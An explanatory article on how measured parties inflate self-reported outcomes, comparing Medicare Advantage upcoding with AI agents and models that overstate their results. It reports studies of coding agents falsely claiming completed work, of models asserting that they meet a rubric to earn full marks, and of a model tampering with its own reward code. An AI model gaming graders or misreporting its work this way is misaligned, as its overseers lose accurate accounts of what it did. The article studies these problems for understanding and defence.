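# Gaming of reward and evaluation signals that rely on self-reported outcomes

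## What a self-reported outcome is and how it enters a reward

A self-reported outcome is a statement that a person, an organisation or a machine makes about its own results. For example, a hospital may report how many patients caught infections on its wards, or an AI system may report whether it finished a user's task. Often somebody then pays, ranks or trains the reporting party based on that statement, so a more favourable report can bring a higher reward even if the results have not changed.

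The *principal* is whoever sets the reward or uses the evaluation, such as a government, a company that trains AI models, or a user. The *measured party* is whoever the principal rewards or judges. The *outcome* is what actually happened, whether or not anyone recorded it, and the *report* is the measured party's own statement about the outcome. *Inflation* is the amount by which the report exceeds the outcome, and it can result from an honest mistake as well as a lie.

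### An insurer and a coding agent

Medicare is the United States' public health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many members join a private plan through Medicare Advantage, and the government pays the insurer a yearly sum for each of them. The sum is larger for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs, which is called *risk adjustment*. It is used because insurers receiving a flat payment would do best by enrolling healthy people. But the insurer itself submits the diagnosis codes. The government is the principal, the insurer is the measured party, the member's health is the outcome and the list of codes is the report.

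*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a brief from the American health-policy research organisation KFF, describes an imaginary plan member, Mr Smith, who is 73 and has diabetes and heart failure. His plan receives $10,943 for the year. If the insurer searches his medical records, finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity and adds that code, the payment rises by 18% to $12,911, even though his health is the same.

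In the other case, the measured party is a coding agent, an AI model that edits files and runs commands to do programming work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely follow each step, so the agent's closing report often becomes the main account of what it did. In one conversation the paper examines, a user complained of errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before the program looked for them, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent discovered only when challenged that its code discarded every database instruction, because each chunk of instructions began with a comment. In a separate sample of 435 work reports, 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

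In insurance, the report enters the reward through a published formula that adds a set amount to the member's risk score for each qualifying code. In AI training and testing, it enters through a *grader*, the person, program or model that turns an AI model's output into a reward or score. A grader doesn't need the agent's report if it starts the server and looks for the tables itself. But one that credits the success stated in the agent's closing message "rewards the report rather than the work", as Yang and colleagues put it.

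Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) observed this in a training run described in *OPD Before RL*. They trained models to answer science questions, and another model scored each answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Under one training recipe, the model increasingly wrote that its answers met the criteria while leaving out the required content. One such answer, to a problem in statistical physics, included claims that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric, and it received full marks. When the researchers had the same judge regrade the suspect answers with no credit for bare claims, the overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Under a second recipe with the same kind of reward, regrading barely changed the score (0.894 to 0.889), so a judge that credits bare claims can lead to this behavior but doesn't always.

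### How training strengthens a false report

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. One widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model produce a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose eight attempts at a task all fail, but three end with a claim of success. A grader that accepts these claims without checking gives each of the three 1 point, while the other five admit the failure and get 0. The average is 0.375, so the update makes claims of success more likely and admissions of failure less likely, whether or not the model wants points or knows that its claims are false.

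In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study a case that is difficult even for a diligent grader. They ask a model whether a program is correct. If the model says the program has a bug and supplies an input that exposes it, a test can confirm the answer. No test can confirm the answer "correct", because tests can reveal bugs but can't prove there are none. Rewarding that answer without checking it therefore also rewards it when the program is faulty, and training can teach the model to bluff.

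In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that a model trained with a reward does not usually come to pursue reward for its own sake, and that reward instead makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. An insurer responds to a payment formula because people inside the company have read it, whereas a model can learn to inflate its reports without representing the reward at all.

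Some models seem to take the grader into account. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares copies of a model that hold opposite beliefs: some believe that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership demands honesty, and others believe the reverse. The belief made little difference to how often the model deceived in a version saved early in reinforcement learning, but much more in a version saved late. Because intent is hard to establish, useful definitions leave it out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) count an *overclaim* whenever an agent's final report claims work that its own record shows it did not do, and they find agents' final reports unreliable by that measure.

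### Why a reported score rises

A reported score can rise for three reasons. The outcome may have improved, as when an agent completes more tasks. The measured party may have recorded true facts that it used to leave out, as the insurer did with Mr Smith's obesity. Or it may have recorded facts that are false. In health care, *upcoding* means recording a diagnosis or service as more serious or better paid than the facts support. *Coding intensity* is a broader term for the number and severity of the diagnoses a party records for equally ill patients. Both fuller recording and false recording raise it, so higher coding intensity is "not necessarily fraudulent", as KFF notes.

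An accusation of gaming is hard to prove because fuller recording and false recording look the same in the totals. Both produce more codes, sicker-looking members, and larger payments. An accuser has to show that particular entries are false, and the measured party can answer that its rivals are careless about paperwork.

This difficulty was central to a long-running American lawsuit. The Justice Department accused the insurer UnitedHealth of keeping $2.1 billion by failing to correct 1.97 million unsupported diagnosis codes. It argued that a treating physician's code was invalid if UnitedHealth's own coders had reviewed the patient's chart and not found the same diagnosis. Suzanne Segal, the court-appointed special master, concluded in her *Report and Recommendation* (2025) that the government lacked any evidence for two essential elements of its case. According to a commentary by the law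 firm Sidley, *Court Confirms That Materiality Is a Required Element*, the department could have compared the codes with the medical records but did not.

The department disputed this, saying it had submitted reviews by its own coders, whose accuracy rates were 95% or higher, according to Insurance Business' *US DOJ asks court to reject report*. The journalist Brendan Pierson also reported at the time that the recommendation was not a final ruling. Whatever the legal merits, a second coder's failure to record a diagnosis is weak evidence on its own that the diagnosis was false. Coders miss true diagnoses as well as rejecting false ones, so two readings of a chart could also differ because the first was more complete.

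An organisation that tries to record diagnoses more fully can also end up recording false ones. Mondaq's *The Villages Health System Settles Medicare Advantage Risk-Adjustment Allegations For $541.5 Million* describes a group of clinics in Florida whose consultants told it in 2016 and again in 2019 that it was "undercoding". Staff began to propose extra diagnoses for old patient records, sometimes more than a year after the visit, and clinicians approved them. The group ended the practice in 2024 after a trial audit and then reported itself. Its own coders reviewed certain high-risk diagnoses for 2023 and found about 54% of them unsupported, while an outside consultant who reviewed the group's retrospective coding found 23% unsupported. The two reviews covered different selections, so neither figure is an overall rate. Many entries passed in each review, as one would expect if the push for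 completeness had added both true and false diagnoses. An "unsupported" diagnosis may also be true, because a patient may have an illness that the record doesn't document.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 60 and claims 90, including all 60 that it completed. The claimed success rate is 90% and the true rate is 60%, so the inflation is 30 percentage points. Someone comparing two agents' headline scores needs to know this inflation. The *gaming rate*, the share of claimed successes that are false, is 30/90, or one third. It helps a user judge whether to trust a single claimed success.

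The gaming rate is 30/90, or about 33%, because the 90 claims include all 60 successes. If the agent had claimed only 50 of its real successes and all 40 of its failures, the inflation would still have been 30 points, but the gaming rate would have been 40/90, or about 44%. The totals alone show only that the gaming rate is between these two values, and the only way to find the exact rate is to check individual claims.

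Suppose an earlier version of the agent completed 55 tasks but forgot to mention five of them, so it claimed 50, all truthfully. The claimed score has risen by 40 points between versions. Better work accounts for 5 of those points, fuller recording for 5 and false claims for 30.

### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and wireheading

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control. *Goodhart's law* is usually shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law about social indicators and gave school test scores as one example.

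Goodhart's law can apply even when the reported number is accurate. In one example from AI research, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle the same checkpoints endlessly instead of finishing the race. Its score was accurate, since the boat did pass those checkpoints, but the designers had chosen the wrong thing to count. With a self-reported outcome, the principal may choose the right thing to count, such as finished tasks or sick patients, and still receive a false number.

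AI researchers call such failures *reward hacking*. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea what they describe as its first formal definition. They compare the true reward, which expresses what the principal wants, with a proxy, the reward that the principal actually uses. A proxy is *unhackable* if increasing the expected proxy reward can never decrease the expected true reward. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, earns on average. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

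J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Their illustration is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A proxy that gives the robot a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone outscores cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy also gives a point for the bedroom, it still ignores the kitchen, but it is unhackable because cleaning fewer rooms never outscores cleaning more.

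A reward that counts claimed successes is hackable because it can rank a worse agent above a better one. An agent that finishes 50 tasks and claims 90 earns more than one that finishes 60 and claims 60. If the only available policies are those that claim exactly what they finished, counting claims ranks them the same way as counting outcomes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves more generally that hackability depends on which policies are available. Across all possible policies, a proxy is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases, where either the proxy or the true reward is constant, or where both rank every policy identically. The paper therefore recommends limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. It also calls its own definition "arguably too strict" and stresses that a hackable reward is far from certain to produce hacking.

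*Correlated Proxies* (2024) treats a reward as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some starting policy. Hacking occurs when the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this condition and describes it as less strict than the one from 2022. This later definition suits self-reports well. Before an agent is rewarded for claiming success, its claims may track its successes closely enough to seem a convenient and reasonable measure. Training on those claims changes the agent, so the correlation may not hold afterwards.

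*Wireheading* means manipulating the measurement itself. Researchers also use the term *reward tampering*. *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, a 2024 paper from the AI company Anthropic, compares reward tampering to hacking an employer's payroll system to add a zero to one's salary. Submitting a false timesheet would be inflation, because the employee gives the system an untrue number without altering the system. For the paper, Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. One task let the model alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished, which amounts to falsifying a self-report. At the end, the model had access to a copy of the code that computed its own reward, and it tampered with the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 trials. The setting was artificial because the researchers had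 deliberately rewarded dishonesty, and the result shows only that a model can go from false reports to tampering. Skalse and colleagues class tampering as a special case of reward hacking and regard the boundary between the two as imprecise.

### Tracing a signal to its inputs

One can find where a report enters a reward by listing every input to the reward and asking who writes each one, who can alter it and who can check it. For the insurer and the coding agent, the answers are roughly as follows.

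| Input | Who writes it | Who can alter it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis code | The clinician, or the insurer after a search of the records | The insurer, before it submits the code | The government, against the medical record |
| Medical record | The clinician | Clinic staff, with the clinician's approval | Somebody who examines the patient |
| Agent's closing report | The agent | The agent | Anyone who holds the log of its commands |
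| Log of commands | The software that runs the agent | Nobody, if the agent cannot write to it | The developer, by repeating the work |
| Test result | The test program | The agent, if it can edit the tests | The developer, with tests that the agent cannot reach |

The tracing has to continue past the first document. An *audit* checks a report against evidence that the measured party did not write. A medical record may not be independent evidence, even when the measured party is an insurer. At the Florida clinics, staff sometimes added wording about monitoring or treatment to the record along with the new diagnosis, so checking the diagnosis codes against the record would have meant comparing two statements by the clinics. The same problem arises when an agent writes both a program and its tests.

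Using a grader can hide a score's reliance on a self-report in the same way. Wang and colleagues studied science answers scored by a separate model, so formally the party being measured had no part in the scoring. But the scoring model had only the answer as evidence, and it gave credit for the answer's claims about itself.

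## Working out whether an inflated report pays

Once a principal knows that a report is used to calculate a reward, it can estimate how much the measured party would gain by inflating the report. The calculations below assume that nobody audits the report.

### A bonus for claiming success

The simplest report is a yes-or-no claim about whether a task succeeded. In the unrefereed preprint *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) models an agent that chooses how much effort to make and then claims success or failure. If nobody checks the claim, any bonus for success makes it best for the agent to claim success, whatever happened. The bonus also doesn't increase effort, because the agent receives it with or without doing the work.

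Suppose careful work raises an agent's chance of success from 40% to 90% and costs the agent the equivalent of $30, and the bonus is $100. If the principal pays only for real successes, careful work is worth 0.9 × 100 − 30 = $60 to the agent and careless work is worth $40, so the agent does better by working carefully. If the principal pays for claimed successes, the agent can collect the bonus either way, so careful work is worth $70 and careless work $100. The principal then pays the full bonus every time for a 40% success rate.

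This result assumes that lying costs the agent nothing. An agent that always told the truth would still earn $60 for careful work and $40 for careless work, even if the principal paid for claims. Now suppose that each false claim costs the agent L dollars, where L is less than the bonus. The agent still claims success every time, but a failure leaves it L dollars worse off than a success. Careful work makes success 50 percentage points more likely, so it pays if 0.5 × L is more than $30, or L is more than $60. This condition doesn't depend on the size of the bonus, so once the bonus exceeds L, raising it buys no more effort and only makes each false claim more expensive for the principal.

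### A report on a scale

Many reports are numbers, such as a risk score or the percentage of tests passed. Let y be the true outcome and r the report, and suppose the principal pays w dollars for each point reported. Suppose also that exaggerating has a cost that grows with the square of the exaggeration, (k/2)(r − y)². The measured party's payoff is then

w·r − (k/2)(r − y)².

Each extra point of exaggeration brings in w dollars. Its cost is k(r − y), which starts at zero and rises as the report moves away from the truth. The party does best by exaggerating until the two are equal, so that k(r − y) = w, and the best report is

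r = y + w/k.

The party therefore inflates its report by w/k points, whatever the true outcome. The inflation doubles if the pay per point doubles and halves if k doubles. With w = 10 and k = 2, the party adds 5 points, which bring in $50 and cost $25. In general, the net gain from inflating is w²/(2k), so doubling the pay per point quadruples the gain.

The number k stands for everything that makes a larger exaggeration harder than a smaller one. For a person, this includes conscience. For a hospital or an insurer, it includes legal risk and the paperwork needed to support a false entry. For an AI model, it means trained honesty, or how strongly training has disposed the model towards accurate reports even when a false one would score better. The formula can describe the model's behaviour even if the model feels no discomfort about exaggerating. The square is assumed for convenience, but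 it is reasonable where people can pass off small exaggerations as rounding or judgement but not large ones.

### How unequal inflation reverses a ranking

Suppose two hospitals score themselves on a 100-point quality scale and receive $10 per point. Hospital A has a true score of 70 and a k of 2, so it reports 75. Hospital B is better, with a true score of 72, but its k is 10, so it reports 73. Anyone who ranks the hospitals by their reports will put the worse one first.

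If both hospitals had a k of 2, they would report 75 and 77. The ranking would be right, and a principal that knew k could subtract 5 points from each report to recover the true scores. When k differs, subtracting the average inflation doesn't fix the ranking. The average here is 3 points, and subtracting it gives 72 and 70, which are still in the wrong order.

Whether the ranking reverses depends on the pay per point:

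| Pay per point | Hospital A reports (true score 70) | Hospital B reports (true score 72) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 70 | 72 | B |
| $4 | 72 | 72.4 | B |
| $5 | 72.5 | 72.5 | Tie |
| $10 | 75 | 73 | A |
| $20 | 80 | 74 | A |

So a self-reported score can rank hospitals correctly while little depends on it, then stop doing so when a payer ties more money to it, even though the hospitals' care and honesty have not changed.

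*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this problem in general. In its model, people differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their "gaming ability", which determines how easily they can push the action up. As the stakes rise, an observer learns more about people's gaming ability and less about their natural actions. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) uses a version in which the natural action corresponds to y and gaming ability to 1/k, and the best response has the same form as r = y + w/k. Gaming ability there can mean skill, resources or willingness to manipulate. The paper points out that the reports would fully reveal the truth if everybody had the same gaming ability.

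The loss of information is easy to calculate when gaming ability is unrelated to the true outcome. The share of the variation in reports that reflects real differences is

Var(y) / (Var(y) + w²·Var(1/k)).

Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and 1/k has a standard deviation of 0.2. At $10 per point, about 86% of the variation in reports reflects real differences in quality. The share falls to 50% at $25 and 20% at $50.

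The problem can be worse if performance and skill at gaming are related. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who buy fake reviews may also tend to cut corners on their products. Frankel and Kartik's formulas imply that if the worst performers are also the best at gaming, a strong enough reward makes a high report a sign of low quality.

*Muddled Information* adds that showing the same action to more observers can make it less informative for those who already relied on it. For example, a hospital's self-reported infection rate might be fairly accurate while only its managers see it, but become less accurate once insurers also use it to set payments. The managers would then lose information they used to have.

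Even when everyone inflates equally, inflation does harm if the scale has a maximum. If every hospital adds 5 points and no report can exceed 100, all hospitals with true scores of 95 or more report 100, and nobody can tell them apart. Kartik finds this bunching in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, which models an informed sender reporting to an uninformed receiver. Some senders bunch at the highest messages however much they lose by lying. A yes-or-no claim is the extreme case, because its scale has only two points and every false claim lands on the top one.

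### Why effort moves towards the report

A measured party can raise its report by doing better work or by inflating the report, and it has limited time for both. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how pay affects the way a worker divides effort between tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Its main example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes expected teachers to drop work on curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills tested.

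In the model, the burden of work depends on the worker's total effort across all tasks, so more effort on one task makes extra effort on the others more burdensome. The worker therefore puts effort where it earns most. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a building contractor hired by a homeowner who can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. If the homeowner pays a bonus for punctuality, the contractor puts all effort into punctuality. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract is a fixed wage, even for a contractor who doesn't mind financial risk. This result depends on the model's assumption that people will do some work without incentive pay.

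Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that the model can also cover activities that affect the measure without benefiting the employer, such as manipulating accounting figures. A footnote describes a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her students test answers in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

The lying-cost formula can be extended in the same way. Suppose that a party can improve its outcome by a points at a cost of (c/2)a², where a higher c means that real work is more expensive, and can still inflate at the cost given earlier. It will then improve by w/c points and inflate by w/k points. The share of the reported gain that is false is

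c / (c + k).

If c measures how hard the work is and k how hard it is to inflate the report, 20% of the reported gain is false when c is 2 and k is 8, and 80% is false when the values are swapped. Inflation should therefore make up most of a reported gain where the work is hard and false claims are easy to make. A coding agent's closing message is an obvious candidate, because claiming to have fixed a bug takes one sentence however hard the bug is. On this account, false claims should be most common on the hardest tasks.

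In this version, raising w increases real work as well as inflation, whereas Su's unchecked bonus produces no work. Exaggerating lowers a party's payoff here, so the party has a reason to improve, because each point of real improvement lets it report one more point without exaggerating further. Su's agent has no reason to earn success because it can claim it without penalty.

Real work can fall if it competes with inflating the report for the same hours. Suppose a clinic has 40 spare staff hours a week. An hour of better care adds 1 point to its reported score, and an hour spent rewriting records adds 3. The clinic earns most by spending all 40 hours on records, and a higher payment per point increases the incentive to do so.

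Medicare Advantage fits the competing-hours version better than the formula c/(c + k). The government pays more for sicker members but doesn't want members to become sicker, so there is no honest improvement for the payment to encourage. The payment can still draw an insurer's staff away from arranging care and towards searching records for diagnoses, even if every diagnosis they find is true.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI models, with the model's designer as the principal. It presents this application as its contribution and does not claim to extend the economic theory.

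### Where the calculation can fail

In the formula r = y + w/k, everybody inflates at least a little, because the first small exaggeration costs almost nothing. But some people and organisations won't file a false report for a small gain. A fixed cost F on any false report, however slight, can represent this reluctance. The party then inflates only if the net gain, w²/(2k), is larger than F. With k = 2 and F = $36, it reports honestly until the pay reaches $12 per point, and above that it inflates by more than 6 points. A principal that tested the scheme at $10 per point would find no inflation and might wrongly conclude that the reports were safe to use at $15.

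Reputation can also keep a party honest, since a false report today may lose it business later. But this works only if somebody eventually discovers the truth. If nobody does, the party that claims the most successes also has the best reputation. Su's model of a continuing relationship has the same requirement, because the principal permanently stops paying bonuses only after a verified failure. The agent does better by working carefully if it gives enough weight to future bonuses, and the weaker the verification, the more weight it must give them. Su also argues that an AI agent needs a lasting identity and memory for this to work, because an agent that starts afresh each time has no future bonuses to lose. Su's theorem is somewhat optimistic, since its proof assumes that a careless agent always loses its bonuses and a careful one always keeps them, when in practice careful work sometimes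 fails too.

Many measured parties, including AI models in training and most hospital clerks, don't calculate the best report, but they can arrive at a similar one by trial and error. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model an agent that secretly chooses which language model to use for a job and how much computation to spend on it. They then replace the calculating principal and agent with bandit algorithms, which try different options and come to favour those that have worked best. Using figures from real models on two sets of test questions, both algorithms settle close to the strategies that the theory predicts. This supports using incentive models for learners that don't calculate, but the agent in the study hides its effort and tools, so the study doesn't test the formula for inflation.

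Training also cannot reinforce false claims of success unless the model sometimes makes them, however many points such a claim would earn. Once these claims earn points, training in effect lowers k. A developer who measures a model's honesty before training and treats it as fixed will therefore underestimate how much the model will inflate its reports afterward.

Telling a model about a reward may do much less. Su ran two models on 60 tasks with checkable results, for a total of 240 runs, and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models actually succeeded (p = 0.62, so chance could easily explain the difference). The experiment compared verified success, so it doesn't settle whether such prompts lead to more false claims. But it suggests that a designer estimating w for an AI model should look at what its training rewarded before considering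 the incentives described in the prompt.

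## How hospitals and insurers inflate what they report to payers

Health-care payers have based payments on diagnoses for more than forty years, so they offer a long record of how people inflate reports that earn money. Medicare uses one formula to pay hospitals and another to pay Medicare Advantage insurers, and each formula affects which diagnoses are worth adding.

### How a hospital's diagnosis becomes a payment

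Until 1983 Medicare largely paid hospitals whatever their care had cost. It then began to pay a fixed sum for each stay, according to the patient's *diagnosis-related group*, or DRG. The calculation has four steps:

1. Doctors and nurses write up the stay in the patient's record.
2. The hospital's coders turn the record into codes, one for the main reason for the stay and others for any further illnesses and operations.
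3. A program uses the codes to assign the stay to a DRG. Each DRG has a weight that reflects how much care such patients usually need.
4. Medicare multiplies the weight by the hospital's base rate.

A hospital that spends less than the fixed sum keeps the difference, so it has a reason to avoid needless tests and long stays. It also has a reason to report patients in a higher-paying group. *Do Hospitals Respond to Changing Incentive Structures?* explains that patients with the same diagnosis can now fall into as many as three groups: those without complications, those with a complication or another relevant illness, and those with a major complication.

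Suppose a hospital's base rate is $7,000 and the three groups for some illness have weights of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4. The hospital receives $4,900, $7,000 or $9,800 for the stay, depending on the patient's group. One extra diagnosis can move the patient up a level, but another of the same severity usually adds nothing. A coder therefore raises the payment most by finding one qualifying complication in the record of a patient who seemed to have none.

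### Evidence from hospitals

In a 1981 article, before the national system began, the physician Donald Simborg warned of *DRG creep*, his term for a deliberate and systematic shift in the cases a hospital reports, made to increase its payments. The average DRG weight of Medicare's hospital patients rose after 1983, but hospitals were also moving simple cases to outpatient clinics, which left sicker people in the beds. In *How Much Change in the Case Mix Index Is DRG Creep?* (1990), Grace Carter, Joseph Newhouse and Daniel Relles attributed part of the rise to coding and part to real changes in patients and treatment.

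Later researchers looked for coding patterns that were hard to explain by patients being sicker. In *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (2004), Elaine Silverman and Jonathan Skinner studied patients with pneumonia and other respiratory infections between 1989 and 1996. The share of these patients that hospitals put in the best-paid group rose by 10 percentage points at non-profit hospitals, 23 points at for-profit hospitals and 37 points at hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership. Patients have no obvious reason to become sicker when a hospital changes owners, but a new owner might hire better coders. The comparison is therefore clearer evidence that ownership affects coding than of how many codes were false.

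*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) studies a change in Medicare's prices. Medicare had automatically placed patients over 69 in the better-paid group of certain pairs. In 1988 it dropped the age rule, so only patients with recorded complications qualified, and the price difference between the paired groups changed. The reform caused large price changes for 43% of Medicare admissions. The increase in recorded complications was concentrated in the diagnoses whose prices had risen most, and there would be no reason for that pattern if hospitals were simply seeing sicker patients.

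Hospitals, especially for-profit ones, responded mainly by moving patients into the codes with the largest price increases. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the diagnoses that now paid better, and they did not treat those patients more intensively or improve the quality of their care. This fits the earlier account of effort, in which a party changes whatever is easiest to change. A coder can reread a record in minutes, without the staff and equipment needed to recruit patients or improve care.

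### How an insurer's diagnoses become a payment

In Medicare Advantage, each member has a *risk score*. The regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), adds up weights for the member's age, sex and recorded conditions, then multiplies the total by a base payment. Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, write the payment for member i as

S_i = C · r_i = C · x_iΛ.

Here C is the base payment and r_i is the risk score. The list x_i has a 1 for each category that applies to the member and a 0 for the rest, and Λ contains the weights. CMS estimates the weights from spending in traditional Medicare, the public plan that pays doctors and hospitals directly, and scales them so the average score there is 1. A weight of 0.186 therefore means a condition is associated with extra yearly spending of about 18.6% of the average.

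Mr Smith, the imaginary member whose insurer added a diagnosis of morbid obesity, shows how the 2026 weights work:

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Man aged 70 to 74 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.166 |
| Heart failure | 0.360 |
| Extra for having both diabetes and heart failure | 0.112 |
| Total before the search of his records | 1.034 |
| Morbid obesity | 0.186 |
| Total after the search | 1.220 |

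KFF prints the heart-failure weight as 0.336, but its total of 1.034 requires 0.360, so the smaller figure is probably a misprint. CMS divides the total by 1.067, which keeps the average score at 1 as coding and spending change over the years, and then deducts 5.9% because private plans code more intensively. With a base payment of $12,000, the calculation before the search is

(1.034 / 1.067) × 0.941 × $12,000 = $10,943.

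With a total of 1.220 it gives $12,911, so the new code is worth $1,968 a year.

The value of a code also depends on the member's other codes. A diabetes code adds 0.166 to the risk score of a member without heart failure, or about $1,757. For a member who already has a heart-failure code, it adds 0.278, or about $2,942, because having both conditions carries extra weight.

Unlike a hospital, an insurer does best by finding every payable condition in every member once a year, including members who have not visited a doctor. Each new category of illness can raise a member's score, but recording the same illness again that year adds nothing. Each year's diagnoses set the next year's payment, so the insurer stops being paid for even an incurable condition if nobody records it for a year.

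### How much higher insurers' scores are

An insurer with high average risk scores may have sicker members or may code diagnoses more intensively. Geruso and Layton separate these explanations by looking at the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county, whether they are in a private plan or traditional Medicare.

Suppose a county has 1,000 people on Medicare with an average risk score of 1, and 100 of them move from traditional Medicare to private plans. If both systems would give each person the same score, the county's average stays at 1, whether the people who move are healthy or ill. If private plans would score each person 0.064 higher, the average rises by 0.0064, to 1.0064. Dividing that rise by the 10% who moved gives the coding difference of 0.064.

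The study covers 3,128 counties from 2006 to 2011. Private enrolment was growing fast because a 2003 law had added a prescription-drug benefit that insurers could combine with their health plans, and it grew much more in some counties than in others. In simplified form, the main equation is

r_ct = γ_c + γ_t + β·θ_c,t−1 + controls + ε_ct,

where r_ct is the average score in county c in year t and θ_c,t−1 is the share of people in private plans the year before. The terms γ_c and γ_t remove permanent differences between counties and changes that affected the whole country in a given year, while ε_ct is whatever remains unexplained. The coefficient β is the coding difference.

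With controls for age and for trends in each state, β is 0.064, meaning that people's scores were about 6.4% higher after a year in a private plan than they would have been in traditional Medicare. A county's average score would rise by the same amount if 39% of its Medicare population actually developed diabetes. After two years, the difference was 8.7%. It may have grown because insurers added more diagnoses the longer a member stayed enrolled, or because people new to Medicare receive diagnosis-based scores only after a delay. The county data cannot separate these explanations.

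The main threat to the result is that private enrolment might have grown fastest where people were becoming sicker. This can be tested because risk scores use the previous year's diagnoses. When someone switches from traditional Medicare to a private plan in January, the new insurer's coding cannot affect that year's score, but an underlying decline in health could. Geruso and Layton found practically no relationship between enrolment and scores in the same year. Enrolment was also unrelated to deaths among older people, to new cancer cases in the parts of the country where an independent registry counts them, and to the part of the risk score based on age and sex, which insurers cannot alter because CMS gets that information from the Social Security Administration.

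Geruso and Layton then followed people in Massachusetts as they turned 65 and left their previous insurance for Medicare. They compared 10,337 people who joined Medicare Advantage with 34,901 who chose traditional Medicare and bought private supplementary cover. They used the same formula to calculate everyone's risk score from insurance claims before and after the switch. The two groups' scores had followed similar paths for three years before the switch. Afterwards, scores in the Medicare Advantage group rose by 4.7 to 5.8% more on average, and the difference was about 10% by the end of the third year.

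These figures may be too low, because claims omit diagnoses that insurers add later from medical records. One large insurer told Geruso and Layton that such additions made up about 20% of the diagnoses it submitted. The sample is also limited to people around 65 in one state and, within traditional Medicare, to those who had bought supplementary cover. Still, the result is close to the national estimate, which came from a different method.

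The Massachusetts data also indicate that some of the additional diagnoses arose because joining Medicare Advantage made people more likely to see a doctor at least once in a six-month period, when an illness could be recorded. But even among people who received care, scores rose more than in traditional Medicare. More members had a first payable condition recorded, and members who already had one had others added. The effect was larger for people who were already ill.

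### Why control over doctors matters

Insurers need doctors to record diagnoses, but doctors may have little interest in doing so. Some insurers give them an incentive by paying groups of doctors partly according to the risk-adjusted payment the insurer receives. The leaders of a large group may then press doctors whose patients have low risk scores to bring those scores up to their colleagues' level.

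Geruso and Layton found that risk scores exceeded those in traditional Medicare by about 16% in plans owned by health-care providers, the largest difference, and by an average of about 6% in all other plans. Scores were about 10% higher in health maintenance organisations, which usually limit members to a network of doctors, and about 7% higher in plans with looser networks. Scores rose less in plans that had no network and paid doctors Medicare's standard rate for each procedure, so they could not reward doctors for diagnoses. These plans could still search records and send nurses to members' homes.

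For-profit and non-profit insurers did not differ significantly, unlike the hospitals in the studies by Dafny and by Silverman and Skinner. The local spread of electronic health records also made little difference. In the lying-cost formula, an insurer's closeness to doctors seems to reduce k, the cost of inflating a report. Geruso and Layton caution that integrated plans may produce higher scores for other reasons.

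If gaming ability varies this much, a uniform deduction cannot correct everyone's report. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a chapter in the annual report of MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, shows that the differences persist. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose coding intensity was below the level that CMS deducts, while eight organisations had average coding intensity more than 20% above traditional Medicare. The deduction therefore pays the first group of plans too little for their members' health and leaves the eight organisations with much of their gain.

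Geruso and Layton calculate the cost to the government by multiplying the coding difference by the base payment. For 2014, a 6.4% difference on a base payment of $10,140 is $649 per member, or $10.2 billion for 15.7 million members. CMS deducted 4.91% that year, which leaves about $151 per member, or $2.4 billion. Using a different method, MedPAC projects $22 billion for 2026 after the deduction.

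The extra payments cost taxpayers money. They also draw people away from traditional Medicare, because insurers pass some of the money to members through lower premiums or better benefits. Geruso and Layton estimate that Medicare Advantage enrollment would have been 17 to 33% lower if CMS had deducted the whole coding gain than if it had deducted nothing. The estimate relies on other studies of how people respond to premiums and assumes that members receive half of any extra payment.

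### Searching records and visiting homes

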